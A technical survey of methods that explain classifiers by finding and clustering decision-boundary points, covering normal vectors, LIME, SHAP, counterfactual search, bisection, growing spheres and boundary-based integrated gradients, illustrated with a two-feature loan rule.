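# Global explanations from clustered decision-boundary points

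## Decision boundaries and the explanations drawn from them

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Most methods for explaining classifiers either explain one prediction at a time or give each input feature a single importance for the whole model. A few methods instead collect points on or near the boundary, record which features matter at each point, and sort the points into a few groups. These groups and their feature weights form a boundary summary, which describes the whole classifier. The literature on boundary summaries is small, and most of its experiments use tables with few features.

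### Scores, boundaries and normal vectors

Most classifiers compute a score for every class and predict the class with the highest one. Write $f_i(x)$ for the score of class $i$ at input $x$, where $x$ is a list of feature values. The boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ then consists of the inputs where $f_i(x) = f_j(x)$ and no other class scores higher. (The second condition only matters with three or more classes, since two losing classes can tie without affecting the answer.)

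In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) define decision boundaries using only the predicted classes. An input lies on the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ if arbitrarily small changes to it can switch the prediction from one to the other. The full decision boundary is the union of these boundaries over all pairs of classes. A computer search seldom finds a point exactly on it, so a boundary point means an input on the boundary or close to it by some stated measure, such as distance or the gap between class scores.

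At a boundary point where the scores are smooth, the normal vector is the normalised gradient of the difference between the two scores:

$$n(x) = \frac{\nabla (f_i - f_j)(x)}{\lVert \nabla (f_i - f_j)(x) \rVert}$$

The difference $f_i - f_j$ is zero everywhere on the boundary, so its gradient, the direction of fastest increase, is perpendicular to the boundary. A small change in a feature with a large entry in the normal vector $n$ moves the input across the boundary, while a small change in a feature with a zero entry alone only moves the input along it. The entries depend on the features' units, so the features need a common scale before their entries can be compared.

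A linear classifier with score $w \cdot x + b$ has a flat boundary, so its normal vector is the same everywhere. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, call this normal the only vector that faithfully explains such a classifier's decisions. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, have boundaries made of many flat pieces, each with its own normal, so a single vector no longer describes the whole boundary.

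### A loan rule with two edges

The smallest example with this problem has two features. A bank approves a loan if the applicant's income is at least 3 and savings are at least 2, both in tens of thousands. With two classes one score is enough (fix the score for refusal at zero), and

$$f = \min(\text{income} - 3,\ \text{savings} - 2)$$

does the job: the bank approves when $f \ge 0$.

With income on the horizontal axis and savings on the vertical axis, the boundary is two straight edges that meet at a corner at (3, 2). One edge runs upward along the line income = 3, and the other runs to the right along the line savings = 2. The normal vector is (1, 0) on the first edge, where only income matters, and (0, 1) on the second, where only savings matter, but the corner has no single normal.

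*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) describes nearly the same situation, using a classifier trained to recognise points in a triangle. The classification depended almost completely on one feature along two of the triangle's edges, while both features contributed at the corners and on the hypotenuse. A feature-selection method run on the whole training set would correctly conclude that the two features are equally important, but it would not show where each one matters.

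### Local, global and regional explanations

An attribution is a list of numbers giving each input feature's weight in a model's behaviour. A local explanation covers one prediction, a regional explanation covers one group of inputs or one part of the input space, and a global explanation covers the classifier's behaviour over all its inputs.

LIME is a local method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It generates random variations of one input, records the classifier's output on each, and fits a linear model with few features to the results. The fit weights each variation by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original input and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The fitted coefficients are the attribution. For a loan applicant with income 9 and savings 1.5, the score nearby is exactly savings − 2, so a narrow fit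 attributes it entirely to savings. A fit wide enough for the samples to reach round the corner also attributes some of it to income. *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), lists this dependence on the sampled neighbourhood among the method's known problems, along with explanations that change from one run to the next.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the input's feature values one at a time, measures how much each reveal changes the expected output, and averages these changes over every possible order. Suppose half of all applicants pass the income test and half pass the savings test, independently,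 and count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The average output is 1/4. For an applicant who passes on income and fails on savings, income gets +1/8 and savings gets −3/8. These add up to −1/4, the difference between this applicant's output of 0 and the average.

SHAP values are usually turned into a global explanation by averaging their absolute values for each feature over many inputs, and the documentation for SHAP's *bar plot* defines global importance this way. *φ-Table* (2025) describes the resulting ranking as the common format for global reports, with no statistical summary of direction or uncertainty. In the loan example above, both features average 1/4. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, found that even an average of zero does not prove that a model ignores a feature. They built a function on ring-shaped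 data that depends on its first feature, although that feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point. This can happen because SHAP also evaluates the function on combinations of feature values that lie off the ring, and the function's values there can cancel the effect. If each column of the data is shuffled before the SHAP values are computed, an average of zero does prove that the model ignores the feature.

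Local values can also mislead. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) considers a function that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For an input with feature 6 negative, features 3 and 4 have no effect. But their Shapley values are generally not zero, because some of the orderings they average over reveal features 3 and 4 before feature 6, when feature 6 could still be positive. Amoukou and Brunel's regional method measures, for each input, how much the prediction worsens when a model cannot use each feature. It then clusters the inputs by those numbers and gives every member of a cluster the cluster's average.

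That clustering takes place in explanation space, the space of the attributions, rather than in feature space, the space of the inputs. The distinction matters for boundary summaries because two applicants on the income edge, one with savings of 2.5 and the other with 40, are far apart in feature space but at the same point in explanation space.

### Counterfactuals and actions

A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that receives a different prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them at £45,000. Ideally a counterfactual changes the input as little as possible, but they add that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the closest one, because some features are easier to change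 than others.

The action is the change written as a vector. Under the loan rule, an applicant at (2, 5) needs the action (1, 0), and an applicant at (2, 1) needs (1, 1). *GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) draws all actions as arrows from a common origin, so readers can compare what different people need regardless of where they start.

Where the boundary is smooth, the shortest action by straight-line distance is parallel to the boundary's normal vector at the point it reaches. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) uses this fact to build a local explanation. The method finds the boundary point nearest the input, samples on both sides of it, fits a linear classifier to the sample, and takes the classifier's coefficients as the direction of least change that switches the class. The relationship fails at a corner. For the applicant at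 (2, 1), the shortest action is a diagonal move to the corner at (3, 2), which is not parallel to either edge's normal.

### Three ways of grouping points

Boundary summaries mostly use standard clustering algorithms. One of these, k-means, divides points into a chosen number $k$ of groups and represents each group by the mean of its members. It alternates between assigning every point to the nearest mean and recomputing the means until the assignments stop changing.

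k-medoids also forms $k$ groups but represents each by one of its own members, the one with the smallest total distance to the others. It therefore works with any measure of distance, and the representative is always a point that really occurs in the data.

Agglomerative clustering starts with each point as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the desired number remains. A linkage rule determines which groups are closest. Complete linkage uses the distance between the two groups' farthest members, while Ward's rule picks the merger that adds least to the spread within groups.

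### Why explain the boundary

A classifier's decision boundary, together with the class assigned to each region it encloses, determines every prediction, so it is a reasonable basis for an explanation. *How to Explain Neural Networks* (2021) states this as a formal equivalence between the decision boundary and an explanation that reproduces the classifier's answer at every input.

Some of the additional detail in a score has no bearing on the decision. Multiplying the loan score $f$ by (1 + savings), which is always positive, does not change whom the bank approves. At the applicant (2, 5), however, it changes the gradient of the score from (1, 0) to (6, −1), as if more savings counted against the applicant. On the boundary, $f$ is zero, so the extra term in the gradient vanishes and the normal vectors do not change.

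Even the gradient of an unaltered score can point towards a boundary that is not there. An applicant at (2, 1.5) falls further short on income than on savings, so the gradient is (1, 0), perpendicular to the line income = 3. But that line is not part of the boundary where savings are below 2, so raising income to 3 leads to another refusal. Wang and colleagues describe the same failure in ReLU networks, where the gradient at an input may be perpendicular to the extension of a boundary piece past its end.

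An explanation of the decision boundary leaves out how far an applicant fell short, so a lender who uses the score to set interest rates needs an explanation of the score.

### The procedure in outline

Methods differ in nearly every detail, but a boundary summary comes out of four steps:

1. Find boundary points, for instance by stepping along the line between two inputs of different classes until the prediction changes.
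2. Measure at each point how much each feature matters. The measurement can be the normal vector, an action, or a yes-or-no record of which features reverse the class on their own.
3. Group the points by position, by attribution, or by both.
4. Report each group's attribution and its size, meaning the share of boundary points in it.

Suppose a search on the loan rule returns 1,000 boundary points, 600 on the income edge and 400 on the savings edge. The summary lists two normals, (1, 0) for 60% of the points and (0, 1) for 40%. Averaging all the normals would give (0.6, 0.4), which is not the normal at any point on the boundary. The percentages need some caution because both edges are infinitely long, so the shares depend on where the search looked as much as on the rule. If a summary is precise enough to predict the classifier's answers, one can also measure its fidelity, the share of inputs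 on which its predictions match the classifier's.

In *Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure*, Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi (2025) select the inputs closest to the opposite class, find a nearby counterfactual for each, and restore the counterfactual's features to their original values one at a time. A feature is relevant at that point if restoring it alone brings back the original class, and its global importance is how often this happens. The result is one ranking for the whole classifier. In *BoXoR-C*, Maratea and Lugubre (2025) keep a record of the relevant features at each point and cluster the points, once in feature space and once in explanation space, so that each group has its own feature frequencies. They tested the method on three tabular datasets, covering income, diabetes and credit risk, with 8 to 14 attributes each.

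## How points on the boundary are found

Most methods for finding boundary points use only the classifier's predicted classes. They submit an input to the classifier and use the predicted class to choose the next input. Each submission is called a query, and queries usually account for most of the resources a search uses.

### Bisection

If a classifier assigns two inputs to different classes, its prediction must change somewhere on the straight line between them. Bisection classifies the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still receive different classes, and repeats until that half is short enough.

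Under the loan rule, the bank refuses an applicant at (1, 5) and approves one at (6, 5). It approves the midpoint, at an income of 3.5, so the decision changes between 1 and 3.5. It refuses the next midpoint, at 2.25, so the decision changes between 2.25 and 3.5. The gap starts at 5 and halves with each query. After nine queries it is $5/2^9 \approx 0.0098$, and the decision changes between incomes of 2.992 and 3.002. In general, shrinking a gap of $D$ to a tolerance $\epsilon$ takes $\log_2(D/\epsilon)$ queries, rounded up.

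*Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a simpler search that walks along the line in small equal steps. With steps of 0.01, getting from an income of 1 to the boundary at 3 takes 200 queries. If the walk continues to the far end of the line, it also reveals any further crossings. A line between inputs of opposite classes can cross the boundary three or five times, and bisection finds one crossing without showing that there are others. The loan rule allows only one crossing because its approved region has no dents or holes, but a neural network's regions can interlock.

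### Bisecting many pairs

Sin and Toutounchian (2025), in *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, use bisection to collect many boundary points, then find a person's nearest counterfactual by picking the closest point that meets the user's constraints (for instance, that age must not fall). They draw random pairs of correctly classified training inputs, one from each class, and bisect each pair until the gap is below a thousandth of the original distance between the two inputs. This takes ten halvings, so a million pairs need about ten million queries. Because the tolerance is proportional to the original distance, the boundary point may be 0.05 off for inputs 50 units apart and 0.005 off for inputs 5 units apart.

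The speed tests used artificial datasets with 2, 10 and 50 features, and a graphics processor that handled the points in batches. When 100,000 boundary points were requested, the method returned all of them in under a second. When a million were requested, it returned 793,845 points for 2 features, 711,436 for 10 and 689,574 for 50, in 2.2 to 6.2 seconds. The method can't produce more points than there are pairs of correctly classified inputs, which may explain the shortfall. An alternative is to lay a grid over the whole feature space and look for neighbouring grid points with different classes. With two features and 150 values for each, the grid search took 28.1 seconds to find 311 boundary points, and with ten features it ran out of memory.

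Even a large number of boundary points can give poor coverage, because each one lies on a line between two data points. The search therefore stays within the region the data span, and with many features, few of these lines pass close to any one input. In a test with 20 features and a small neural network, the nearest boundary point was on average 2.195 away from the input, while a gradient-based method from the Alibi software library found counterfactuals at an average distance of 0.890. With two features, the distances were nearly equal, at 1.532 and 1.513. Sin and Toutounchian attribute the larger distance with 20 features to their points being sparse, and suggest adding more starting points in small balls around the data.

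Sparsity matters less for summarizing the boundary, which requires only a sample of boundary points, than for finding the boundary point closest to one person. A summary will still miss any part of the boundary that no line crosses. Using only correctly classified inputs makes such gaps more likely, because inputs in a small misclassified pocket are never used as endpoints, and the boundary around the pocket is found only if a line between other inputs passes through it.

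Sin and Toutounchian code each category as a whole number and leave the boundary points unrounded, so a point can have a marital status of 1.4, which matches no category.

### Growing spheres

A search can also start from a single input with no second input to aim at. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed the growing spheres algorithm for users who have neither the training data nor any knowledge of the classifier's workings. It has three steps:

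1. Sample $n$ random inputs in a small ball of radius $\eta$ around the starting input.
2. If any of them has a different class, the boundary may be closer still, so halve the radius and sample again. Repeat until every sample has the original class.
3. Sample outward in thin shells, each starting where the last one ended, until some sample has a different class. Return the nearest such sample.

The result is an input on the other side of the boundary, generally not a point on it. The refused applicant at (2, 5) is at a distance of 1 from the nearest boundary point, (3, 5), so with shells 0.1 wide, the first approvals can only appear in the shell between 1 and 1.1. A typical one might be (3.02, 5.3), slightly past the boundary and some way to the side. Bisecting between the applicant and this sample would give a boundary point at about (3, 5.29), though still not the nearest one.

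*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) distinguishes strong from weak counterfactuals. A strong counterfactual is the nearest possible input with another class, so every closer input keeps the original class. A weak counterfactual is any input with another class. Growing spheres searches for a strong counterfactual but cannot guarantee finding one, because its random samples can miss a thin region of the other class in an inner shell.

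The search requires many queries. Laugel and colleagues used 10,000 samples per layer and an initial radius of 0.001, with all features scaled to the same range. At those settings, finding a boundary 0.1 away takes about 100 layers, or a million queries, for one starting input.

Random sampling also gets worse as the number of features grows. Suppose the boundary is flat. With two features, a good share of random directions point roughly toward the nearest point on it. With 784 features, the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit, a random step typically moves only about 1/28 of its length ($1/\sqrt{784}$) in that direction, and even the best of 10,000 steps moves only about a seventh. The first sample to cross the boundary therefore tends to be several times further away than the nearest boundary point, and most of its change from the starting point is noise.

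Laugel and colleagues remove some of this noise in a second stage, which undoes the smallest changes one at a time for as long as the new class holds. This leaves a short list of changes. They tested the method on a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) trained to predict from 58 features whether a news article would get more than 1,400 shares. No article in the test set needed changes to more than 17 features, and 80% needed at most nine. One article predicted to be unpopular needed only two changes. The least-shared article it referred to needed 2,016 more shares, and a measure of its keywords' popularity had to rise by 913.

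### Attacking forward and back

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that changes a classifier's prediction. Many attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's output, which leads towards the boundary far more directly than random sampling. They usually overshoot the boundary a little. A second attack, started from the resulting point and aimed back at the original class, gives a point just on the original class's side, so the boundary lies between the two points.

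Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used this idea to study image classifiers. They trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, to return images that look like the originals but that the classifier assigns to a different, chosen class. A second autoencoder reversed the change. They then bisected between the two outputs until the classifier's probabilities for the two classes differed by less than 0.0001.

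That stopping rule measures closeness by probability, not distance. Where the probabilities change slowly, a point can meet the rule and still be some way from the boundary. A random forest's probabilities move in jumps, so the difference may never get small enough to meet the rule, however short the line becomes. Stopping when the line reaches a set length works for any classifier.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to explain single predictions. It makes 150 copies of the input with random noise added, none more than 0.2 away from it after scaling. It attacks each copy to move it across the boundary and then back, and fits a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, to the 300 resulting points. As in LIME, the coefficients are the attribution. Three versions use gradient-based attacks, and a fourth uses HopSkipJump, which needs only the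 classifier's predicted labels.

They tested all four versions on six public datasets with 6 to 54 features, covering credit default, income, breast cancer, mushrooms, car ratings and forest cover. For each dataset they trained three types of neural network, an ordinary one and two designed for tabular data (TabNet and TabTransformer), for 18 classifiers in total. They compared the versions with LIME and three of its variants on 100 test inputs per dataset, and repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds.

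An explanation is stable if it stays the same when the input changes slightly. Khadka and colleagues list the five most important features before and after a small random change, then divide the number of features in both lists by the number in either. If four features are in both lists, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. The four versions of ABLE averaged between 0.901 and 0.932. LIME averaged 0.878. Its best variant, GLIME, averaged 0.903, slightly above the version of ABLE that uses only the classifier's answers. A version of ABLE was the most stable method for 12 of the 18 classifiers, including four ties.

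Khadka and colleagues measure fidelity with $R^2$, which compares the local model's probabilities with the classifier's. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting a constant. The versions of ABLE averaged between 0.831 and 0.906, against 0.502 to 0.612 for LIME and its variants. ABLE had the best score for 16 of the 18 classifiers. The other two were TabNet models, and the researchers suggest that small input changes that flip the prediction may be harder to find in such networks.

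Khadka and colleagues measured each baseline's fidelity on samples from that baseline's own procedure, so these scores do not come from a common test. A high score is harder to get when a method samples a wider area, which may explain part of the gap. The stability scores are easier to compare because they tested every method with the same kind of change to the input.

Producing the pairs takes few queries. Khadka and colleagues report that the fastest gradient-based version needs 300 queries per explanation, while LIME typically uses 5,000 samples. ABLE gives only local explanations, but someone building a boundary summary could run the same forward and reverse attacks from inputs across the data and bisect each pair.

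### Searching along the training data

Sin and Toutounchian credit their use of bisection to *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*. That method also starts from a single input, but it searches only towards training data. It picks the $k$ nearest training inputs of the opposite class, bisects the line to each, and keeps the boundary point closest to the starting input. With 1,000 neighbours, as in one of its experiments, and ten halvings per line, this takes 10,000 queries. The number of queries hardly depends on how many features there are, because each search runs along a single line.

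How close the method gets to the nearest boundary point depends on the available neighbours. Suppose the refused applicant at (2, 5) has two approved neighbours, at (5, 4) and (3.5, 7). The line to the first crosses the income edge at (3, 4.67), and the line to the second crosses it at (3, 6.33). The method keeps the closer crossing, (3, 4.67), which is 1.05 from the applicant, although the true nearest boundary point is 1 away.

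This method uses the neighbours only as targets and finds the boundary points by bisection on the way to them. Other methods skip the bisection and work with data points near the opposite class, as Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi's ranking does with a percentile rule. These points have the advantage of being real cases, but they need not be close to the boundary. If the nearest approved applicant to a refused one at (1, 5) is at (6, 5), the two are 5 apart, and the boundary is 2 from the first and 3 from the second. A selection based on distances between data points may also leave out points that are close to the boundary. A refused applicant at (2.9, 30) is only 0.1 from the boundary, but if nobody else has savings near 30, the nearest approved applicant is far away and the refused applicant may not be selected.

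### Inputs that no real case resembles

When there are only two features, nearly any point on the boundary could describe a real applicant. But data with hundreds of features fill only a tiny part of the space, and the boundary extends into regions where the classifier had no training examples. A search in raw feature space can easily find boundary points in those regions.

Laugel and colleagues applied growing spheres to images of the digits 8 and 9. They write that the images it found were not proper digits, and that a person would probably still recognise one of them as a noisy copy of the original. Bisection between two real images has a different problem, because the points on the line are mixtures of both. When Karimi and colleagues bisected between random pairs of clothing pictures, the boundary points showed a pair of trousers and a pullover at once.

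The problem also affects tabular data. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to real data of its class. An unjustified one may reflect a quirk of the model in a region without data. They found a high risk of producing unjustified counterfactuals for several datasets, and most methods did not distinguish the two kinds.

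Whether such points are a defect depends on the purpose of the analysis. They are part of the classifier's boundary, and someone looking for weaknesses may want them. But a summary that includes them also describes decisions the classifier may never have to make.

One remedy is to search in a latent space. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each input into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the input from that list, and the latent space is the space of these lists. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* runs its bisection there for images. At each step it rebuilds an image from the midpoint and classifies it, which avoids classifying two overlaid images. Distances are also more meaningful than in pixel space, since a slight shift of an object or a change of lighting can alter thousands of pixels without changing anything a person would notice.

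The paper tested this on 128 × 128 images of artificial flowers, generated from five parameters. A flower belonged to class A if

$$0.33\,\text{PL} + 0.33\,\text{PW} + 0.33\,\text{C} < 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.33\,\text{PL} + 0.33\,\text{PW} + 0.33\,\text{SL} > 0.4,$$

where PL and PW are petal length and width, C is colour and SL is sepal length. Like the loan rule, this gives a boundary of two flat pieces, but here the classifier sees only pixels. Users have to label some images with attributes such as "long petals", and the method states its attributions in terms of those. The comparison measured the cosine similarity between each attribution and the true coefficients, where 1 means the same direction. Averaged over 50 images, the similarity to the better-matching piece was 0.925, against 0.719 for a version of LIME adapted to the same latent space. A single linear model fitted to all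 the training data reached 0.454, even though it had the five original parameters to work with.

The advantage was smaller on real photographs. For a classifier that recognises smiling women, the two methods' directions reached the boundary after almost the same distance, 2.0 and 2.1 latent units. Both also showed that the classifier reacted to open mouths and blur. A map of important pixels could not have shown the effect of blur, because blur affects the whole image.

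Searching in a latent space adds a second model, the autoencoder, which makes its own errors. The most serious is that the classifier may assign a rebuilt image a different class from the original, so the search starts on the wrong side of the boundary. This happened for 26% of the flower images with ordinary training, and for 10% when training also rewarded the autoencoder for preserving the classifier's output. The experiments used only images that kept their class. The search also misses any part of the boundary that the autoencoder cannot produce, including the parts very close to real images that adversarial attacks exploit.

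### More than two classes

With $C$ classes there are up to $C(C-1)/2$ pairwise boundaries, which is 1 for two classes, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. Some pairs of classes may not share a boundary, but finding out requires searching for one. Karimi and colleagues collected points for all 45 pairs of the ten digits and approached each boundary from both sides.

Bisection needs a small change when the midpoint can belong to a third class. The search can treat every class other than the first as the other side, but it may then find the first class's boundary with a class other than the intended one. Karimi and colleagues wanted boundary points between a specific pair of classes, so they counted reaching a third class as a failure. On handwritten digits, searches between random pairs of training images succeeded in 79% of cases for one network and 48% for another. On CIFAR10, a set of small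 colour photographs in ten classes, they succeeded in 12% and 14%. Starting from their forward-and-back pairs raised this to 71% and 74%, because a short line close to the boundary leaves less room for a third class. ABLE guards against the same problem by targeting the original class in the reverse attack.

### How the search sets each edge's share

Different searches can produce different group sizes in a boundary summary, even with the same classifier and data. Suppose the loan rule is applied to 20 applicants. The ten at (5, 6) are approved, the seven at (5, 1) fail on savings, and the three at (1, 6) fail on income.

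Bisecting all 100 pairs of approved and refused applicants gives 70 points on the savings edge, at (5, 2), and 30 on the income edge, at (3, 6). Searching instead for the boundary point nearest each of the 20 applicants gives 13 points on the income edge and 7 on the savings edge. The ten approved applicants are 2 away from the income edge and 4 from the savings edge, so all ten lead to the income edge. Each refused applicant leads to the edge for the requirement they failed.

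The second result also depends on the units. If the bank records savings in hundreds of thousands instead of tens of thousands, the approved applicants are at (5, 0.6), 0.4 from the savings edge, and all ten switch to that edge.

| Search | Income edge | Savings edge |
|---|---|---|
| Bisect every opposite-class pair | 30% | 70% |
| Nearest boundary point from each applicant | 65% | 35% |
| The same, with savings in hundreds of thousands | 15% | 85% |

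Changing the units does not change the shares from bisection, because stretching an axis keeps straight lines straight and leaves each crossing on the same edge. A different mix of applicants can change them. If three had failed on savings and seven on income, bisection would have put 70% of the crossings on the income edge.

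## Reading feature importance from the direction of the boundary

The normal vector can serve as an attribution because the larger a feature's entry is in absolute value, the less that feature must change on its own to reach the boundary. For a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of $w \cdot x + b$, the normal is $w$ scaled to length 1. If an input lies at a distance $d$ from the boundary and only feature $k$ may change, it must change by $d/|n_k|$ to reach the boundary, where $n_k$ is the feature's entry in the normal. With a normal of (0.8, 0.6) and a distance of 0.12, the required change is 0.15 for the first feature and 0.2 for the second.

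Wang and colleagues point out that several popular gradient-based methods return the same vector for a linear classifier, up to a scale factor and a constant. Their results differ only when the boundary curves. If a classifier approves everything inside a circle, the normal at angle $\theta$ is $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Only the first feature matters at the rightmost point, only the second at the top, and both matter equally halfway between. Each normal describes a short stretch of the boundary, which is shorter where the boundary curves more sharply.

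### Computing the normal

For a neural network, software can compute the gradient of $f_i - f_j$ at the boundary point exactly. For classifiers that return scores but no gradients, Lee and Landgrebe (1993), in *Decision Boundary Feature Extraction for Non-Parametric Classification*, estimate the gradient by changing each feature slightly in turn and dividing the change in the score by the change in the feature. This takes about one extra query per feature. The estimates can be poor if the score is not smooth, and in their classifier a few nearby training samples could dominate the result. *Analytical Decision Boundary Feature Extraction for Neural Networks* (2000) reports that such estimates were inaccurate and slow for neural networks, and that exact gradients worked better.

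For classifiers that return only a class, Lee and Landgrebe suggest finding the smallest change in each feature that alters the class, and using the reciprocals of these changes as the entries of the normal. The change needed in feature $k$ is $d/|n_k|$, so its reciprocal is proportional to $|n_k|$. In the example above, the changes are 0.15 and 0.2, their reciprocals are 6.67 and 5, and scaling these to length 1 gives back (0.8, 0.6). The starting point has to lie slightly to one side of the boundary, because on the boundary every change would be zero.

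The linear fit in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* also needs only classes, and scaling its coefficients to length 1 gives an estimate of the normal. As with LIME, a sample wide enough to extend around a corner of the boundary mixes the directions of both edges. A very small sample can also mislead. Each tree in a random forest splits on one feature at a time, so the forest's boundary is a staircase of flat steps, and the exact normal on any step points along a single feature's axis. A sample must cover several steps to show the overall slope.

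### Explaining one prediction with a nearby normal

A saliency map is the gradient of the predicted class's score at the input. As the loan rule showed, this gradient can point towards a boundary that is not there. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a boundary-based saliency map, which takes the gradient at the nearest boundary point instead. But this map describes only one piece of the boundary, and a neural network's boundary may have many pieces close to the input.

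Their second method takes in more of the surroundings. It builds on integrated gradients, which compares an input $x$ with a reference input $x'$, called the baseline, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

$$\text{IG}_k(x) = (x_k - x'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The usual baseline is all zeros, which for image inputs is a black image. Wang and colleagues use the nearest boundary point as the baseline instead and call this version boundary-based integrated gradients.

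The loan rule shows how much the baseline matters. An approved applicant with income 8 and savings 4 has a score of $\min(8-3,\ 4-2) = 2$. On the first quarter of the line from (0, 0) to this applicant, income is further below its requirement than savings are below theirs, so the gradient is (1, 0). On the other three quarters it is (0, 1). Income therefore gets $8 \times 1/4 = 2$ and savings get $4 \times 3/4 = 3$. Starting instead from the nearest boundary point, (8, 2), gives income 0 and savings 2. This second result identifies the requirement that the applicant comes closest to failing, but it does not show that an income below 3 would also lead to a refusal.

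Both boundary methods use the gradient of one class's score, but the normal to the boundary is the gradient of the difference between two scores. Suppose two classes have the scores $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_2$. The boundary is $x_1 = 0$ and its normal is (1, 0). The gradient of the first score is (1, 1), which gives weight to $x_2$ even though increasing $x_2$ raises both scores equally. With several classes, the vectors that Wang and colleagues call normals may therefore not be perpendicular to the boundary.

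Finding the nearest boundary point of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Wang and colleagues ran three kinds of adversarial attack and kept the closest result. For ResNet50, an image classifier, the attacks found a point with a different class for 72.1% of the ImageNet photographs. For the rest, the procedure returns the last point of the first attack, which is still on the original side of the boundary.

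The comparison used 1,500 photographs, each with a box around the main object, and measured how much of the positive attribution fell inside the box. On the standard network, the share was 54% for boundary-based integrated gradients and 50% for the usual version with a black baseline. The boundary-based and ordinary saliency maps both reached 47%. Using only the normal at the nearest boundary point therefore gave no improvement, and the gain came from combining gradients along the line from that point to the image. The gain was small, and averaging the ordinary gradient over noisy copies of the image gave a slightly higher share, 55%. A low share doesn't necessarily mean that an attribution is wrong, because the network may have relied on the background.

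### When ordinary gradients are close to the normal

We would not need to search for a boundary point if the gradient at the input already matched the normal. Wang and colleagues give two conditions under which the gradient nearly matches it.

One is that the gradient changes slowly. Suppose it changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance around the input $x$, and the nearest boundary point $x'$ lies within that neighbourhood. Write $g(x)$ for the gradient at the input and $n$ for the gradient at $x'$, this time without scaling it to length 1. Then

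$$\lVert n - g(x) \rVert \le \lambda \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

This follows directly from the assumption, so its usefulness depends on which networks satisfy that assumption. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that robustly trained networks tend to satisfy it. Robust training uses adversarial examples to teach a network to keep its prediction when the input changes slightly.

The other condition is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. For a network with a single layer, the theorem bounds the difference between the two gradients by an amount proportional to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. More noise should therefore bring the gradient closer to the normal. However, the proof in the 2021 version has a gap. It requires the nearest boundary point to lie within a certain radius, but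 smoothing only guarantees that the boundary is at least that far away.

The evidence for deep networks is therefore empirical. On ImageNet, the average difference between the gradients at the input and at the boundary point was 8.48 for the standard ResNet50. It was 0.41 for a version trained to withstand input changes of length up to 3, even though the boundary was almost five times further from the input. Some of this drop may come from shorter gradients, because the measure depends on their length as well as direction. In a separate test with 500 images, the difference also shrank as the smoothing noise increased.

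*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations* (2023) gives another possible reason why robust networks have clearer attributions. It found that adversarial training aligned the gradients with the data manifold, the small part of the input space that realistic images occupy. Both reasons can apply to the same network. But if attributions look sensible because they align with the data manifold, a vector can be an accurate normal to the boundary and still look like noise.

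### Baselines on the boundary

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, also recommend the nearest boundary point as a baseline, for a different reason. A baseline should be neutral, and on the boundary between two classes the classifier gives both the same score. A black image may look neutral to a person even though the classifier confidently assigns it to a class. Morasso and colleagues add that the baseline should lie within the range of the data, because the classifier has learned little about the space outside it.

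Choosing the boundary point nearest the input also keeps the line between them from crossing the boundary anywhere else, since any other crossing would be nearer to the input. In one of the paper's two-feature examples, the line from a distant boundary point to the input crossed the boundary a second time. The gradient peaked at both crossings, and the attribution mixed the directions of two different pieces of the boundary.

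The search starts at an input and moves towards a randomly chosen example of the opposite class. It takes longer steps when the predicted probability is further from 0.5. Whenever the prediction changes, the search turns towards an example of the other class, and it stops once the probability is close enough to 0.5. It collects many boundary points this way, and the user picks the one closest to the input.

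With this baseline, no feature gets a negative attribution if the gradient's direction is constant along the line. The difference between the input and the baseline is $d\,n$, where $n$ is the unit normal, and the gradient is $s\,n$ for some positive $s$. The attribution of feature $k$ is the product of their $k$-th entries, $s\,d\,n_k^2$. Squaring removes the sign of $n_k$, so the attribution doesn't show whether a higher value helps or hurts. Morasso and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the difference and the averaged gradient separately.

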